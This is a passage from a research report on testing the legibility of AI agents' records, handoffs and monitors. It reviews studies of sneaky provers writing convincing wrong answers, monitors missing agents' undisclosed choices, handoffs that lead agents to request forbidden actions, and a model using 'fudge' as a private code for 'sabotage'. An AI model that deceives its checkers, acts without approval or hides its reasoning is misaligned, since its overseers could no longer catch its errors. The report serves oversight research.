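A text that is easy to read can therefore leave out most of the work. The marquee firm's agent might write "ordered the van on Wednesday to be safe". Anyone can follow that, but it omits the two refusals that led the agent to suspect a new notice period.

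Emmons and colleagues grade only correct answers to difficult problems. On easy problems, a model may not need the written steps to reach its answer, so they could be a justification added afterwards. When an answer is wrong, the text may be poor because the model's reasoning was confused, so the grade would partly measure ability. These choices suit the study's purpose, but they exclude the failures that an agent's owner would most want to understand.

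Emmons and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the grader and checked it by damaging good chains of thought in known ways. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut the legibility score to between 0 and 50 per cent of the maximum, while deleting steps lowered the coverage score but often left legibility high. This is good evidence that the grader notices severe damage, but weaker evidence about human understanding, because a capable model may fill in gaps that would keep a person from following the reasoning.

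Five models from 2025 all scored above 97 per cent for legibility and above 95 per cent for coverage. These differences are too small to rank the models. When Emmons and colleagues switched the grader to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the legibility score of one model, Qwen3 235B, fell from 97.3 to 93.6 per cent, a bigger drop than the gap between the best and worst models under the first grader. They intend the scores mainly as a baseline for detecting later declines, such as after a change in training methods, and near-perfect scores suit that use.

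Neither scale measures faithfulness, meaning whether the text reflects the process that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues argue that nobody can measure this directly because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation. Suppose the marquee agent chooses between two van companies and writes a clear, complete argument that the first is cheaper once fuel is included. It might have chosen that company only because it was listed first. A tester could reverse the list and run the task again. If the agent now picks the other company and argues for it just as fluently, the stated reasons probably didn't determine its choice. If the choice stays the same, the tester has ruled out only list order as a hidden influence.

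### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

A reader can sometimes check an answer without knowing how the model reached it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train models to write answers that are easy to check. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school maths problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, estimated whether each solution was correct.

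Training alternated between the verifier and the prover. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then received one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, it earned them for incorrect solutions that did so. The next verifier trained on the new solutions.

The pair was meant to have two properties. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those written to fool it. Both matter, because a verifier that accepted everything would never reject a correct solution but would also never catch an incorrect one. Similarly, if 90 of 100 solutions are correct, a person who approves them all without reading them is right 90 per cent of the time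 but catches none of the 10 incorrect ones.

Training a prover only to be correct produced the highest accuracy, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to evaluate. The game produced clearer but less accurate solutions, a trade-off Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. As training went on, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the only reader used in training was a model. This supports using a small model in place of human readers, at least in school maths, where every problem has one known answer.

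People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, because the errors became subtler. Legibility tests therefore need to include wrong solutions, because readers might approve a polished solution more often whether or not it is right, and a test with only correct solutions would not reveal this.

### Finding errors in finished work

An agent's finished work is a record of what it did. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could find errors in such work when nothing drew attention to them. They asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail in another two, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the remaining two. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could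 read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Each silent defect broke one stated requirement. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In a timetable task, the code used "less than or equal to" where it needed "less than", so it merged classes that ran back to back.

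Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 per cent. The rate ranged from one of 12 for the timetable to nine of 12 for billing. Their average confidence that their solution met all the requirements hardly varied, at 4.08 on a five-point scale for the timetable and 4.50 for billing. Of the 43 ratings given after a missed defect, 34 were a 4 or a 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far each attempt got.

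| Stage reached | Attempts, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by less targeted means. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so the amount of checking was a poor sign of understanding. The largest loss came when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code without naming a risk to look for. A record listing the requirements that the automatic checks had not tested might help at this stage, but the study didn't include one.

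The share of silent defects fixed also rose with skill, from 17 per cent among self-described beginners to 39 per cent among intermediate programmers and 57 per cent among advanced programmers. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but they show why a detection rate is hard to interpret without a description of the readers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

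Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't show that the people who missed it would have found it with another five minutes.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were somewhat informative. The ratings averaged 4.14 when participants caught a silent defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Of the 16 people who caught one defect and missed the other, ten gave the higher rating to the task where they caught the defect. But people who generally gave high ratings did not check more than others, so a tester could use these ratings to compare one reader's tasks but not to compare different readers.

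The study measures how well people oversee an agent, which depends on more than the legibility of its work. To isolate legibility, a tester would have to show similar readers the same defect in two records that present the work differently. This control is essential because the tasks differ so much that a clear record of the timetable task could easily score worse than a confusing record of the billing task.

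### Choices the user never saw

Some of the most important things to find in an agent's record are reasonable choices that the user would have wanted to make herself. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitors can find such choices. The monitors are language models that read a software agent's work on the user's behalf. The benchmark has three parts of 100 examples each.

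| Part | How the testers built it | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Deleted 484 requirements from written specifications | Choices in the code that the specification no longer covers |
| SilentSwap | Made five changes to each program that its existing tests did not detect | Where the code departs from its specification |
| FeedbackTrace | Cut off real coding sessions just before the user objected to something | The decision that the user should have had a chance to confirm |

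In one FeedbackTrace example, an agent cleaning up after a session risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep. The monitor receives the session up to that point but not the user's later complaint. It has to identify the risky decision and cite one or two pieces of evidence.

Eight monitors scored between 0.26 and 0.51 out of 1 for identifying the decision when they read the original history. A full match with the reference answer earned 1 and a partial match earned 0.5. On average, three of the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 67 per cent of sessions in the shortest third and 42 per cent in the longest third, though the sessions may have differed in ways other than length. Sun and colleagues ran the models with their extra reasoning switched off or set low, so the scores may understate what the models could do.

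SilentSwap scores how well a monitor understands the changes in each program. The monitor gets 1 if it describes all five correctly, 0.5 for four, and 0 for three or fewer. A monitor that correctly described three of the five changes in every program would therefore score 0.

Sun and colleagues also rearranged the records. Their program, which uses no language model, groups each request with the agent's actions and replies, sorts the groups by task and keeps links to the original text. Comparing a monitor's results on the two versions is close to a direct test of a record's legibility, because the reader is the same and the evidence comes from the same session. With the rearranged record, the share of sessions in which a monitor cited correct evidence rose by 3 to 12 percentage points for each of the eight monitors.

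The improvement in identifying the decision itself is less certain. Seven of the eight monitors improved, and the average gain across all monitors was about 0.05. Two language models graded these answers, and their scores differed by almost 0.10 on average. For every monitor, both sets of scores led to the same conclusion about whether the rearranged record helped, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

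A monitor can also find more of the decisions worth reporting by raising more alerts. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 sessions that contained such a decision with 50 that did not. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading the original histories, raised an alert in 90 per cent of the first group and 88 per cent of the second, so its alerts barely distinguished the two. GLM-5.3 did much better with the rearranged record, raising alerts in 54 and 16 per cent. But if only 50 of every 1,000 real sessions contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would still raise 27 correct alerts and 152 false ones. About six of every seven alerts would be false, and an owner might soon stop reading them.

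Sun and colleagues built FeedbackTrace only from decisions that a user eventually noticed and objected to. It therefore leaves out choices that nobody noticed, which are the strongest reason for having a monitor. SpecGAP and SilentSwap partly fill this gap because the testers know what they removed or changed. All the readers are models, so the benchmark doesn't show whether the rearranged records would help people.

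### Testing a record on its readers

Suppose the marquee firm wants to choose between a one-page weekly summary and the agent's full log. It recruits three groups of 20 people with similar knowledge of the business. One group reads the summary, one reads the log, and one sees no record. Everyone predicts the agent's next actions. The two groups with a record also look for errors planted among mostly correct entries, such as a deposit recorded against the wrong customer. The results below are invented.

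| Measure | Summary | Full log | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average clarity rating, out of 5 | 4.6 | 2.4 | – |
| Next actions predicted correctly | 80% | 70% | 55% |
| Planted errors found | 30% | 60% | – |
| Correct entries wrongly flagged | 10% | 10% | – |
| Average time taken | 10 min | 50 min | – |

Which record is better depends on what the reader has to do, although going by the ratings alone would mean choosing the summary for every purpose. Someone who has to direct the agent should read the summary, which improves predictions by 25 points over no record in ten minutes, while the log improves them by 15 points in 50. Someone who has to check the agent's work would find twice as many errors with the log as with the summary. But people reading the log for only ten minutes might find fewer errors than people reading the summary, so a firm whose owner has ten minutes a week should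 run the test with that limit.

Correct prediction takes the least work to measure, because testers can check each prediction against the agent's next action. It needs the comparison group without a record, since people can often guess what a routine agent will do. Defect detection takes more preparation but is the best evidence that a reader can catch a mistake, provided the tester also counts false alarms. Time taken is useful only alongside prediction or defect detection, because the quickest reader may have skipped most of the record. Clarity ratings can help predict whether people will open a record, but a high rating is poor evidence that they have understood it.

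## Legibility across handoffs and long projects

A test of the marquee agent's weekly summary in January may not predict how well people will understand the agent in December. By then the log is much longer, and the agent has condensed its early notes several times, so "no vans from Harlow's, they damaged the Patels' lawn" now reads "no Harlow's". The agent has also started using "J-hold", after a customer called Jarvis, to mean any booking it will release unless the customer pays by Monday. The office manager used to price every job by hand but hasn't priced one since the spring.

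If she answers fewer questions about the agent's work correctly in December, the agent may be keeping worse records, the firm may have more work to follow, or her own skill and attention may have declined. These causes call for different remedies, so a tester needs to separate them.

### The takeover test

A handoff is the transfer of unfinished work to another person, agent, session or model version. A proposed takeover test would measure legibility by staging handoffs at fixed points, such as the end of months 1, 6 and 12. A new collaborator would receive the agent's record, answer questions about the agent's goals, commitments and reasons, and then continue the work on a copy of the firm's systems.

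The tester measures the share of questions the collaborator answers correctly, the time until their first correct contribution, and the share of constraints they break. A first correct contribution might be a quote that includes the discount the agent promised. A good result on one measure can hide a failure on another. For example, a collaborator who does nothing breaks no constraints, and one who answers 19 of 20 questions correctly may still break the most important promise.

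In the invented results below, returning readers are people who have supervised the agent since taking the test in month 1, when they also averaged 90 per cent.

| Readers | Month | Work to take over | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1 | All 20 open bookings | 90% |
| New | 12 | 20 of the 60 open bookings | 80% |
| New | 12 | All 60 open bookings | 65% |
| Returning | 12 | All 60 open bookings | 55% |

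The returning readers' score fell by 35 points. New readers' scores fell by 10 points on the same amount of work, which suggests the agent's records contributed to the decline. They fell by another 15 points when the work tripled. Returning readers scored 10 points below new readers on identical work, which suggests the returning readers themselves had changed.

This split is fair only if the 20 bookings in month 12 are as complicated as those in month 1 and the groups of new readers are equally skilled. It could also understate the returning readers' decline, because a year of knowing the customers should have raised their scores. To check for this, the tester could give returning readers an unfamiliar firm's records in both months.

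### Agents taking over from agents

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) ran a similar test with coding agents. They interrupted an agent at up to three points in each of 75 software repair tasks, which gave 181 handoffs. At each handoff, a successor continued from the same files, with or without a record of the earlier work. The table shows the results when both agents used the same Qwen model. An event is one action by the model or one result from a tool.

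| What the successor received | Median events | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Files only | 99 | 46.4% |
| Files and full log | 41 | 52.5% |
| Files and prose summary | 53 | 51.4% |
| Files and structured notes | 55 | 50.8% |

The summary saved about four-fifths as many events as the full log, with a starting prompt about a ninth as long. With two other successor models, it saved a little over half as many. The records had less effect on whether the successor solved the task. In 61 of the 181 handoffs, the first agent had already fixed the problem, so its successor only had to avoid breaking the repair. A takeover test should also include a files-only group for comparison.

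A successor agent can solve the task without keeping earlier commitments. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, tested this on 739 synthetic tasks, each with 8 to 17 requirements, such as keeping a plan the user had chosen or not repeating a completed change of address. These are the results for GPT-5.4.

| What the successor received | Average share of requirements met | Tasks with every requirement met |
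|---|---|---|
| End of the transcript | 89.7% | 44.7% |
| Prose summary | 87.3% | 42.8% |
| Structured notes | 92.8% | 52.1% |
| Full history | 94.5% | 57.9% |
| Correct current state, supplied by the testers | 98.3% | 85.3% |

Even with the full history, the successor missed at least one requirement in 42 per cent of tasks, because it still had to work out which earlier decisions applied. The advantage of structured notes is less certain. When Li and colleagues added a check that the successor had reported the order's status correctly, five of the six models completed fewer tasks with structured notes than with the end of the transcript, though most of these differences could be due to chance.

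### Notes written from notes

Over a long project, each summary often becomes the source for the next. If every monthly rewrite kept 90 per cent of the reasons in the previous one, about 28 per cent (0.9¹²) would remain after a year.

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measures how much learning is lost in handoffs, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one round each, and each passed the next a note of at most 300 characters. A note of that length could hold enough information to play well, since a model given the designer's own 300-character note won 95.8 per cent of its games. Yet all six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19 and 48 per cent of what they gained from a full history.

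Changing agents caused no loss when each agent received the complete record. When agents still received only 300 characters but the writer could consult every earlier round, the chain recovered 70 to 82 per cent of the loss in the games where it was largest. Telling writers to record evidence or keep a ledger made little difference. Liu concludes that a note can contain only what its writer has worked out, so a rule that takes several rounds to see is lost when nobody passes those rounds on.

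The marquee agent might lose the contractor's new notice period in the same way. Two refusals in April and three in May would together be enough to infer the 72-hour rule, but if April's summary records only "contractor unreliable", a successor that sees just that summary and May's log has less evidence for the rule. The agent should therefore write each summary from the full log, so the firm has to keep the log.

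### Requirements that become optional

A summary can mention everything important and still mislead its reader about what is compulsory. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied simulated office tasks in which a missing approval should have stopped an action. In one task, an agent has to send a document outside the company before a deadline, but policy requires a security review first. A reviewing agent correctly reports that the approval is missing, but the handoff then describes it as a formality that can wait until afterwards. The agent that carries out the task sees the handoff but not the policy. It acknowledges the missing approval and asks to send the document anyway.

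The main experiment had 1,296 runs across six model configurations. The reviewer had identified the problem correctly in all of them, and the permissions never changed. Each type of altered handoff had a matched control that passed on the requirement directly. The testers counted a requirement as deactivated if the handoff omitted it, left out essential parts, or presented it as a caveat or a later check. The table shows the control and six of the altered types.

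| How the handoff treated the requirement | Requirement deactivated | Forbidden action requested |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly (control) | 0% | 0% |
| Left the next agent to resolve it | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Condensed it over several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar past case or exception | 38.3% | 24.2% |
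| Condensed it within a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |

A tester who checked only the final action would miss many of the cases where the requirement had been deactivated. Condensing the requirement over several handoffs deactivated it more often than leaving it to the next agent did, but led to about half as many forbidden requests.

Sun, Wang and colleagues tested the effect of repairing the record on 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, running each through two versions of the final stage. Without repairs, the final agent recognised the requirement in 6.2 per cent of runs and requested the forbidden action in 85.2 per cent. They then inserted four facts: that the action must stop, what was missing, who could approve it, and what to do in the meantime. Recognition rose to 99.2 per cent and forbidden requests fell to zero. When they left out the instruction to stop, recognition fell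 to 40.6 per cent and the agent requested the forbidden action in 7.0 per cent of runs. It made no forbidden requests when they left out any one of the other facts.

Telling the final agent to check for authorisation, without repairing the handoff, also reduced forbidden requests, to 1.6 per cent. But 95.3 per cent of the handoffs still had a deactivated requirement, so anyone else who relied on them would face the same problem.

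These rates don't show how often requirements weaken in ordinary work, because the testers chose framings likely to weaken them. The testers also told the final agent to trust the handoff and not to treat caveats as a reason to stop, so a weakened handoff was likely to lead to a forbidden request. The full repair also replaced the handoff's recommended action with a safe one, which could explain some of the improvement. But the repair that omitted the safe alternative didn't change the recommendation and still prevented every forbidden request.

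The evidence that the handoffs themselves were damaged is stronger. Five other models judged the requirement deactivated in 1.6 per cent of handoffs in a mostly intact group and 90.5 per cent in an altered group, without knowing how the testers had produced each handoff. They agreed with the original scoring much less often, 65 per cent of the time, on whether a handoff preserved who was responsible. Deactivation rates also varied by model, from 16.2 per cent for Qwen3.5-397B to 70.4 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro with its extra reasoning switched off, across all conditions including controls.

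### Scoring the fidelity of a handoff

*Facts Without Rules* (2026) gives a way to score the survival of limits and facts separately. A language model compares the handoff with its source and gives each item 1 if the handoff preserves it, 0.75 if it paraphrases it, 0.35 if it weakens it, and 0 if it omits it. The score is the average:

survival = (1/n) Σ sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the mark for item i and n is the number of items. Suppose the marquee agent's handoff preserves all five facts about a wedding. Of the four limits on what its successor may do, it preserves two, weakens one and omits one. Facts score 1.0 and limits score (1 + 1 + 0.35 + 0) / 4 = 0.59, a difference that a single average would hide. Partial credit seems too generous for binding limits, though, because a successor may treat a weakened limit as no limit at all. It would be safer to report how many binding limits the handoff weakened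 or omitted.

*Neither Layer Alone* (Shen, 2026) defines handoff fidelity as "metadata preservation across sessions, agents, or model versions". Metadata here means information about a record, such as its source and date, how certain it is, and whether something newer has replaced it. Shen proposes handoff fidelity as one of five measures for long-running agents, but gives no formula for it and reports no test of it.

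Shen's argument for the measure compares two histories that leave the same instruction, to email a supplier after confirming approval. The approval is current in one history, but someone has withdrawn it in the other. If the handoff omits the date and the withdrawal, the next agent can't tell the histories apart, so Shen argues that it must act wrongly in one of them. That is slightly too strong, because an agent that asked whether the approval still held would be safe in both. But asking takes time, and an agent that had to confirm every inherited fact would gain little from the handoff.

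Preserving metadata may not be enough either. Shen warns that a new model can weigh the same stored record differently from the old one, so a perfect fidelity score would not guarantee the same behaviour. A takeover test could detect this because it covers what the successor does.

### What people do with an agent's work

Much of the history of a joint project is missing from the agent's own log. *KOLAB* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded the screens of 50 professionals from 40 occupations for 115 hours as they worked on problems from their own jobs, mainly with Claude. The professionals responded to an agent's output 692 times. They used the output unchanged in 65.9 per cent of cases, modified it in 19.1 per cent and rejected it in 15.0 per cent. In legal work, they modified the output in 41 per cent of cases.

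People made many of these decisions outside the chat. One architect liked how an agent had zoned a floor plan but rebuilt the walls in the design program Revit to fix the circulation. The agent's log would show only that it had delivered a plan, so a successor relying on the log might continue from the wrong version. A handoff record therefore needs to include what people changed and rejected.

An agent can't reliably fill this gap by guessing. Hayati and colleagues asked models to predict whether a professional would adopt, modify or reject an output. On a measure that combines precision and coverage, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49 and GPT-6 Astra, tested on about half of the cases, scored 0.51. Always guessing "adopt" scored 0.27. Showing the models more of the project's history didn't consistently help.

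The recordings also suggest that people need time to work without the agent. Those who reported having a clearer plan worked alone for longer before turning to it. Collaboration ratings were slightly lower in sessions where the person and the agent worked in parallel more often, though the parallel work may not be the cause. One sound designer waited almost 20 minutes for Claude to analyse a video and felt obliged to keep up with it.

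KOLAB covers projects with many steps, but its sessions lasted 69 minutes on average, so it can't show whether collaborators understand each other better or worse after months. The researchers also encouraged participants to use the agent at least five times in one session and at every step in the other, so the recordings don't show how often people would choose to use it.

### Private shorthand

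Several authors expect that agents working mostly with other agents will drift towards language people can't read. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) includes this drift among the failures that can arise when agents interact. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) cites research in which groups of agents trained for reward often developed private codes, and attempts to translate the codes were unreliable. It also cites a report that OpenAI's o3 model consistently used "fudge" to mean "sabotage" in its written reasoning.

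*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes agents that pass each other a model's internal caches instead of text. The caches carry more information than text would, but they leave an outsider with nothing to read.

This evidence shows that private codes can form, especially when training rewards results and nobody needs to read the messages. The evidence is weaker for an office assistant that writes its notes in English for an owner who reads them. "J-hold" is closer to ordinary office jargon, which a glossary can explain.

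*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) measures language drift in models trained with rewards for answers that a program can check. It tests how well outside models can follow the trained models' written reasoning. It also tests whether other models trained this way can follow it, to see if their language drifts in the same direction.

A tester could use the same idea on the marquee agent's notes by giving them to new human readers and to a fresh copy of the agent, with and without a glossary. If only the copy understands the notes, the problem is probably shorthand, and a glossary should help the people. If neither the people nor the copy can understand them, the notes are probably missing information. This is only a proposal. The copy may also guess better than a person, so the tester should check its answers against the log.

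Agents can also agree on a shared vocabulary. *Verifiable Semantics* tests agents on the same events and certifies only the terms they apply in the same way. Restricting agents to certified terms reduced disagreement by 72 to 96 per cent in simulations and by 51 per cent with fine-tuned language models. But two agents can agree on a term that the office manager has never seen, so she would have to take part in the certification too.

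### The supervisor's skill and attention

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when the machine fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents. Supervisors approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely, and they lose skills they no longer use. The paper cites experienced programmers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and felt distant from the code they had to review.

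It also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could favour confident, simplified reports that make errors harder to notice.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on research into older automation and chatbots, along with self-reports and early studies of coding agents. That evidence makes it plausible that people who supervise agents lose skill or attention, but doesn't establish how much someone loses after supervising one agent for a year. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for permission to act partway through a long plan.

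The paper suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. This can be a sign of inattention, but an office manager who has learned the agent's habits may also review faster. The paper also recommends planting known errors in the agent's work, which would help to distinguish inattention from expertise.

Such tests need plenty of planted errors. If the manager caught eight of ten in January and five of ten in December, a fall at least that large would occur about 17 per cent of the time even if her ability hadn't changed. Planted errors also take up the attention they are meant to measure, and monitoring can become a way of judging staff. If her detection rate really has fallen, she could price some bookings by hand each week to keep in practice.

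### Whether summaries and tools are enough

Good evidence supports part of the claim that nobody needs to follow every step because a good summary or search tool can restore legibility. In *Handoff Debt*, short notes gave successors much of the benefit of the full log, and in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, restoring four facts was enough to stop every forbidden request.

But the readers in both studies were models, which don't get bored or forget how to do the work. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the case for better tools, but point out that readers need skill and attention to use an explanation, and that an explanation can increase trust in a wrong answer. Better summaries also can't fix a schedule that gives one person 300 approvals a day.

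The reply therefore seems right about the record but doesn't fully account for the reader. The marquee agent could keep binding requirements word for word in a separate list, write each summary from scratch using the log, and link each statement to the log entry that supports it. The office manager could then read one page and look up only what surprised her. But she can't be surprised by something the summary omits, so the firm should plant some errors in the log and check whether they appear in the summary.

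## Testing whether a metric measures its named property

Suppose the marquee firm's delivery contractor is accepting 95 of every 100 requests again by May, and the agent gets a high recovery score. The agent may have learned the 72-hour rule. But customers may also have started booking earlier because summer was coming, in which case the score mostly reflects the season. The tester needs separate evidence to show whether the score measures the agent's recovery.

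### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem first, because they can't observe anxiety or intelligence directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Cronbach and Meehl argued that a test of such a property gets its meaning from a theory that predicts how the scores should behave. Testers check those predictions to gather evidence that a score measures the property it is named after, which is called construct validity. A theory of recovery predicts, for example, that an agent that can rewrite its notes will score higher than one that can't, and that scores will fall as shifts get larger. If a prediction fails, the measure may be poor, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have tested the prediction badly.

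Campbell and Fiske added a second requirement in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Different measures of one property should agree with each other, and they should agree less with measures of other properties. They recommended measuring several properties by several methods, since two scores can agree just because they share a method.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied these ideas to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. Twenty-nine reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that many were meant to measure a property that was vaguely defined or disputed. Only about 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Omitting these is especially risky for persistent agents, because a long stream of tasks may contain only one or two shifts.

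### Coverage

A recovery score applies only to the kinds of shift tested. The 26 silent changes that Huang and colleagues used in ReScopeBench are unevenly spread.

| What changes | Changes | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 11 | 9 |
| Location or structure of resources | 4 | 4 |
| Available items or time slots | 4 | 2 |
| Permissions | 3 | 3 |
| Tools that can complete an operation | 2 | 2 |
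| Several of these at once | 2 | 2 |

Three of the four changes to available items replace train services in a railway-booking environment, so they are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a torn marquee. Every change also takes effect at once and can be discovered with the agent's tools. This leaves out gradual changes, such as a contractor's vans arriving a little later each month, and changes the tools can't detect, such as a new rule that can be learned only by phone.

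The mix of shifts in a test can change the measured recovery rate even when each kind is well tested. Suppose an agent recovers from 80 per cent of rule changes and 40 per cent of permission changes. A test with four rule changes for every permission change would give a recovery rate of 72 per cent. A firm that meets the two kinds equally often would see 60 per cent. Reporting a separate rate for each kind lets the firm weight them by how often it meets each one.

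A sample of later requests can also miss rare ones. If one request in 100 concerns tax records, a random sample of 20 requests has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of containing none. An agent that had deleted all the tax records could then get a perfect option-preservation score. To test legibility, the tester needs readers similar to the owner, the office manager and the accountant's agent.

### Agreement between judges

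A measure is repeatable if it gives nearly the same result when someone runs the test again. Results can vary with the judge, the shifts in the test, the readers, or luck.

GPT-6 Astra grades the agents' notes in ReScopeBench. To check its grading, Huang and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol grade the same notes without seeing Astra's decisions. Over 433,850 decisions, the two judges agreed on 98.79 per cent of those about structure and 99.24 per cent of those about rules. Chance explains little of this agreement, since two judges who each credited a random 60 per cent of facts would agree 52 per cent of the time. Their scores for update coverage and recovery timeliness correlated at 0.98 or higher across 360 combinations of model and environment.

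Huang and colleagues treat this as evidence of consistency, not accuracy. Both judges are OpenAI models and used the same instructions and reference answers, so they could make the same mistakes. Both are also among the 20 models tested, although the judge doesn't see which model wrote the notes. Some results remained uncertain despite the close agreement. On average, agents recorded structure more completely than rules by 4.79 points in Astra's scores and 3.86 in Sol's.

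Comparing a judge's scores with people's is a stronger check. *PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether personal agents do better on later tasks because of what they saved from earlier ones. Two of the researchers scored 48 samples from 0 to 1 without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. Their scores were within 0.25 of each other on 97.9 per cent of samples, but the judge, MiniMax-M2.7, was within 0.25 of their average on only 68.8 per cent. Random errors of that size would largely cancel out over hundreds of answers, but errors that favour one agent's writing style would not, and 48 samples are too few to rule those out.

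### How many shifts a test needs

Suppose a tester wants to distinguish an agent that recovers from 60 per cent of shifts from one that recovers from 75 per cent. The tester accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a difference between equal agents and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The number of independent shifts that each agent must face is roughly

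n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149.

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to the chosen risk and power. With 26 independent shifts, a measured recovery rate of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. This margin doesn't apply directly to ReScopeBench, which reports graded scores instead of a recovery rate. Its changes are also not fully independent, since three of them alter the same environment's rules on carbon credits.

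Running the same shifts repeatedly is a poor substitute for adding new ones. Suppose recovery scores on a scale from 0 to 1 have a standard deviation of 0.4 between shifts and 0.3 between runs of the same shift. The standard error of the average is

√(0.4² / S + 0.3² / (S × K)),

where S is the number of shifts and K is the number of runs of each. Running 26 shifts once gives a standard error of 0.098. Running each of them ten times takes 260 runs and reduces it to 0.081, while running 104 different shifts once takes fewer than half as many runs and reduces it to 0.049. The same reasoning applies to later requests and to readers. If three people each answer 50 questions about an agent's log, the tester has 150 answers but still only three readers.

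Testing both agents on the same shifts can reduce the number of shifts needed, because a hard shift then counts against both. Suppose that in every 100 shifts, the better agent alone recovers from 20 and the weaker agent alone from 5. The difference is still 15 points, but about 85 shared shifts would be enough. Pairing barely reduces the number if one agent's success on a shift is unrelated to the other's.

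Some published differences are too small to detect with a realistic number of runs. Xue and colleagues ran two versions of an agent called Hermes three times each. Access to saved state raised the original version's score by an average of 0.13 (standard deviation 0.04 between runs) and the modified version's by 0.15 (standard deviation 0.06). Xue and colleagues do not claim that the modified version has a stable overall advantage, which seems right, because confirming a true difference of 0.02 would take about 100 runs of each version.

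### Agreement and separation

Two measures of recovery should correlate more with each other than with general skill. Huang and colleagues published two such measures, update coverage and recovery timeliness, for 20 models. This allows a rough check, using the score without notes as a proxy for general skill. The correlations in the table were calculated for this report from those scores.

| Models included | Coverage and timeliness | Timeliness and skill | Coverage and skill |
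|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| The 16 that scored at least 50 with notes | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| The same 16 without GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.05 |

Across all 20 models, the recovery scores narrowly pass the test. The four weakest models do badly at nearly everything, which raises all three correlations. Leaving them out makes recovery look much more distinct from skill. But when the two models with the lowest update coverage among the remaining 16 are also left out, timeliness correlates slightly more strongly with skill than with update coverage. The result depends too much on the choice of models to show that recovery is a separate property. Comparing memory systems that all run on one model would be a better test, because the model's general skill would stay the same.

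Huang and colleagues also examined whether the knowledge in an agent's notes before a task predicts its score on that task. When they adjusted only for the score without notes, the rank correlations were 0.436 for knowledge of structure and 0.447 for knowledge of rules. When they also adjusted for model, task and position in the stream, the correlations fell to 0.149 and 0.096, so much of the original association came from differences in these three factors. But a strong correlation would be surprising even if the notes were very useful, because the measures cover everything an agent could know about an environment and a single task needs only a small part of that.

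Recovery and legibility scores share a method when the same model judges an agent's notes for both. Campbell and Fiske's design would help show how much of the scores' agreement comes from the judge. Suppose the two scores correlate at 0.8, but the legibility score correlates at only 0.4 with how well people predict the agent's next action. The judge may then be rewarding tidy notes in both scores.

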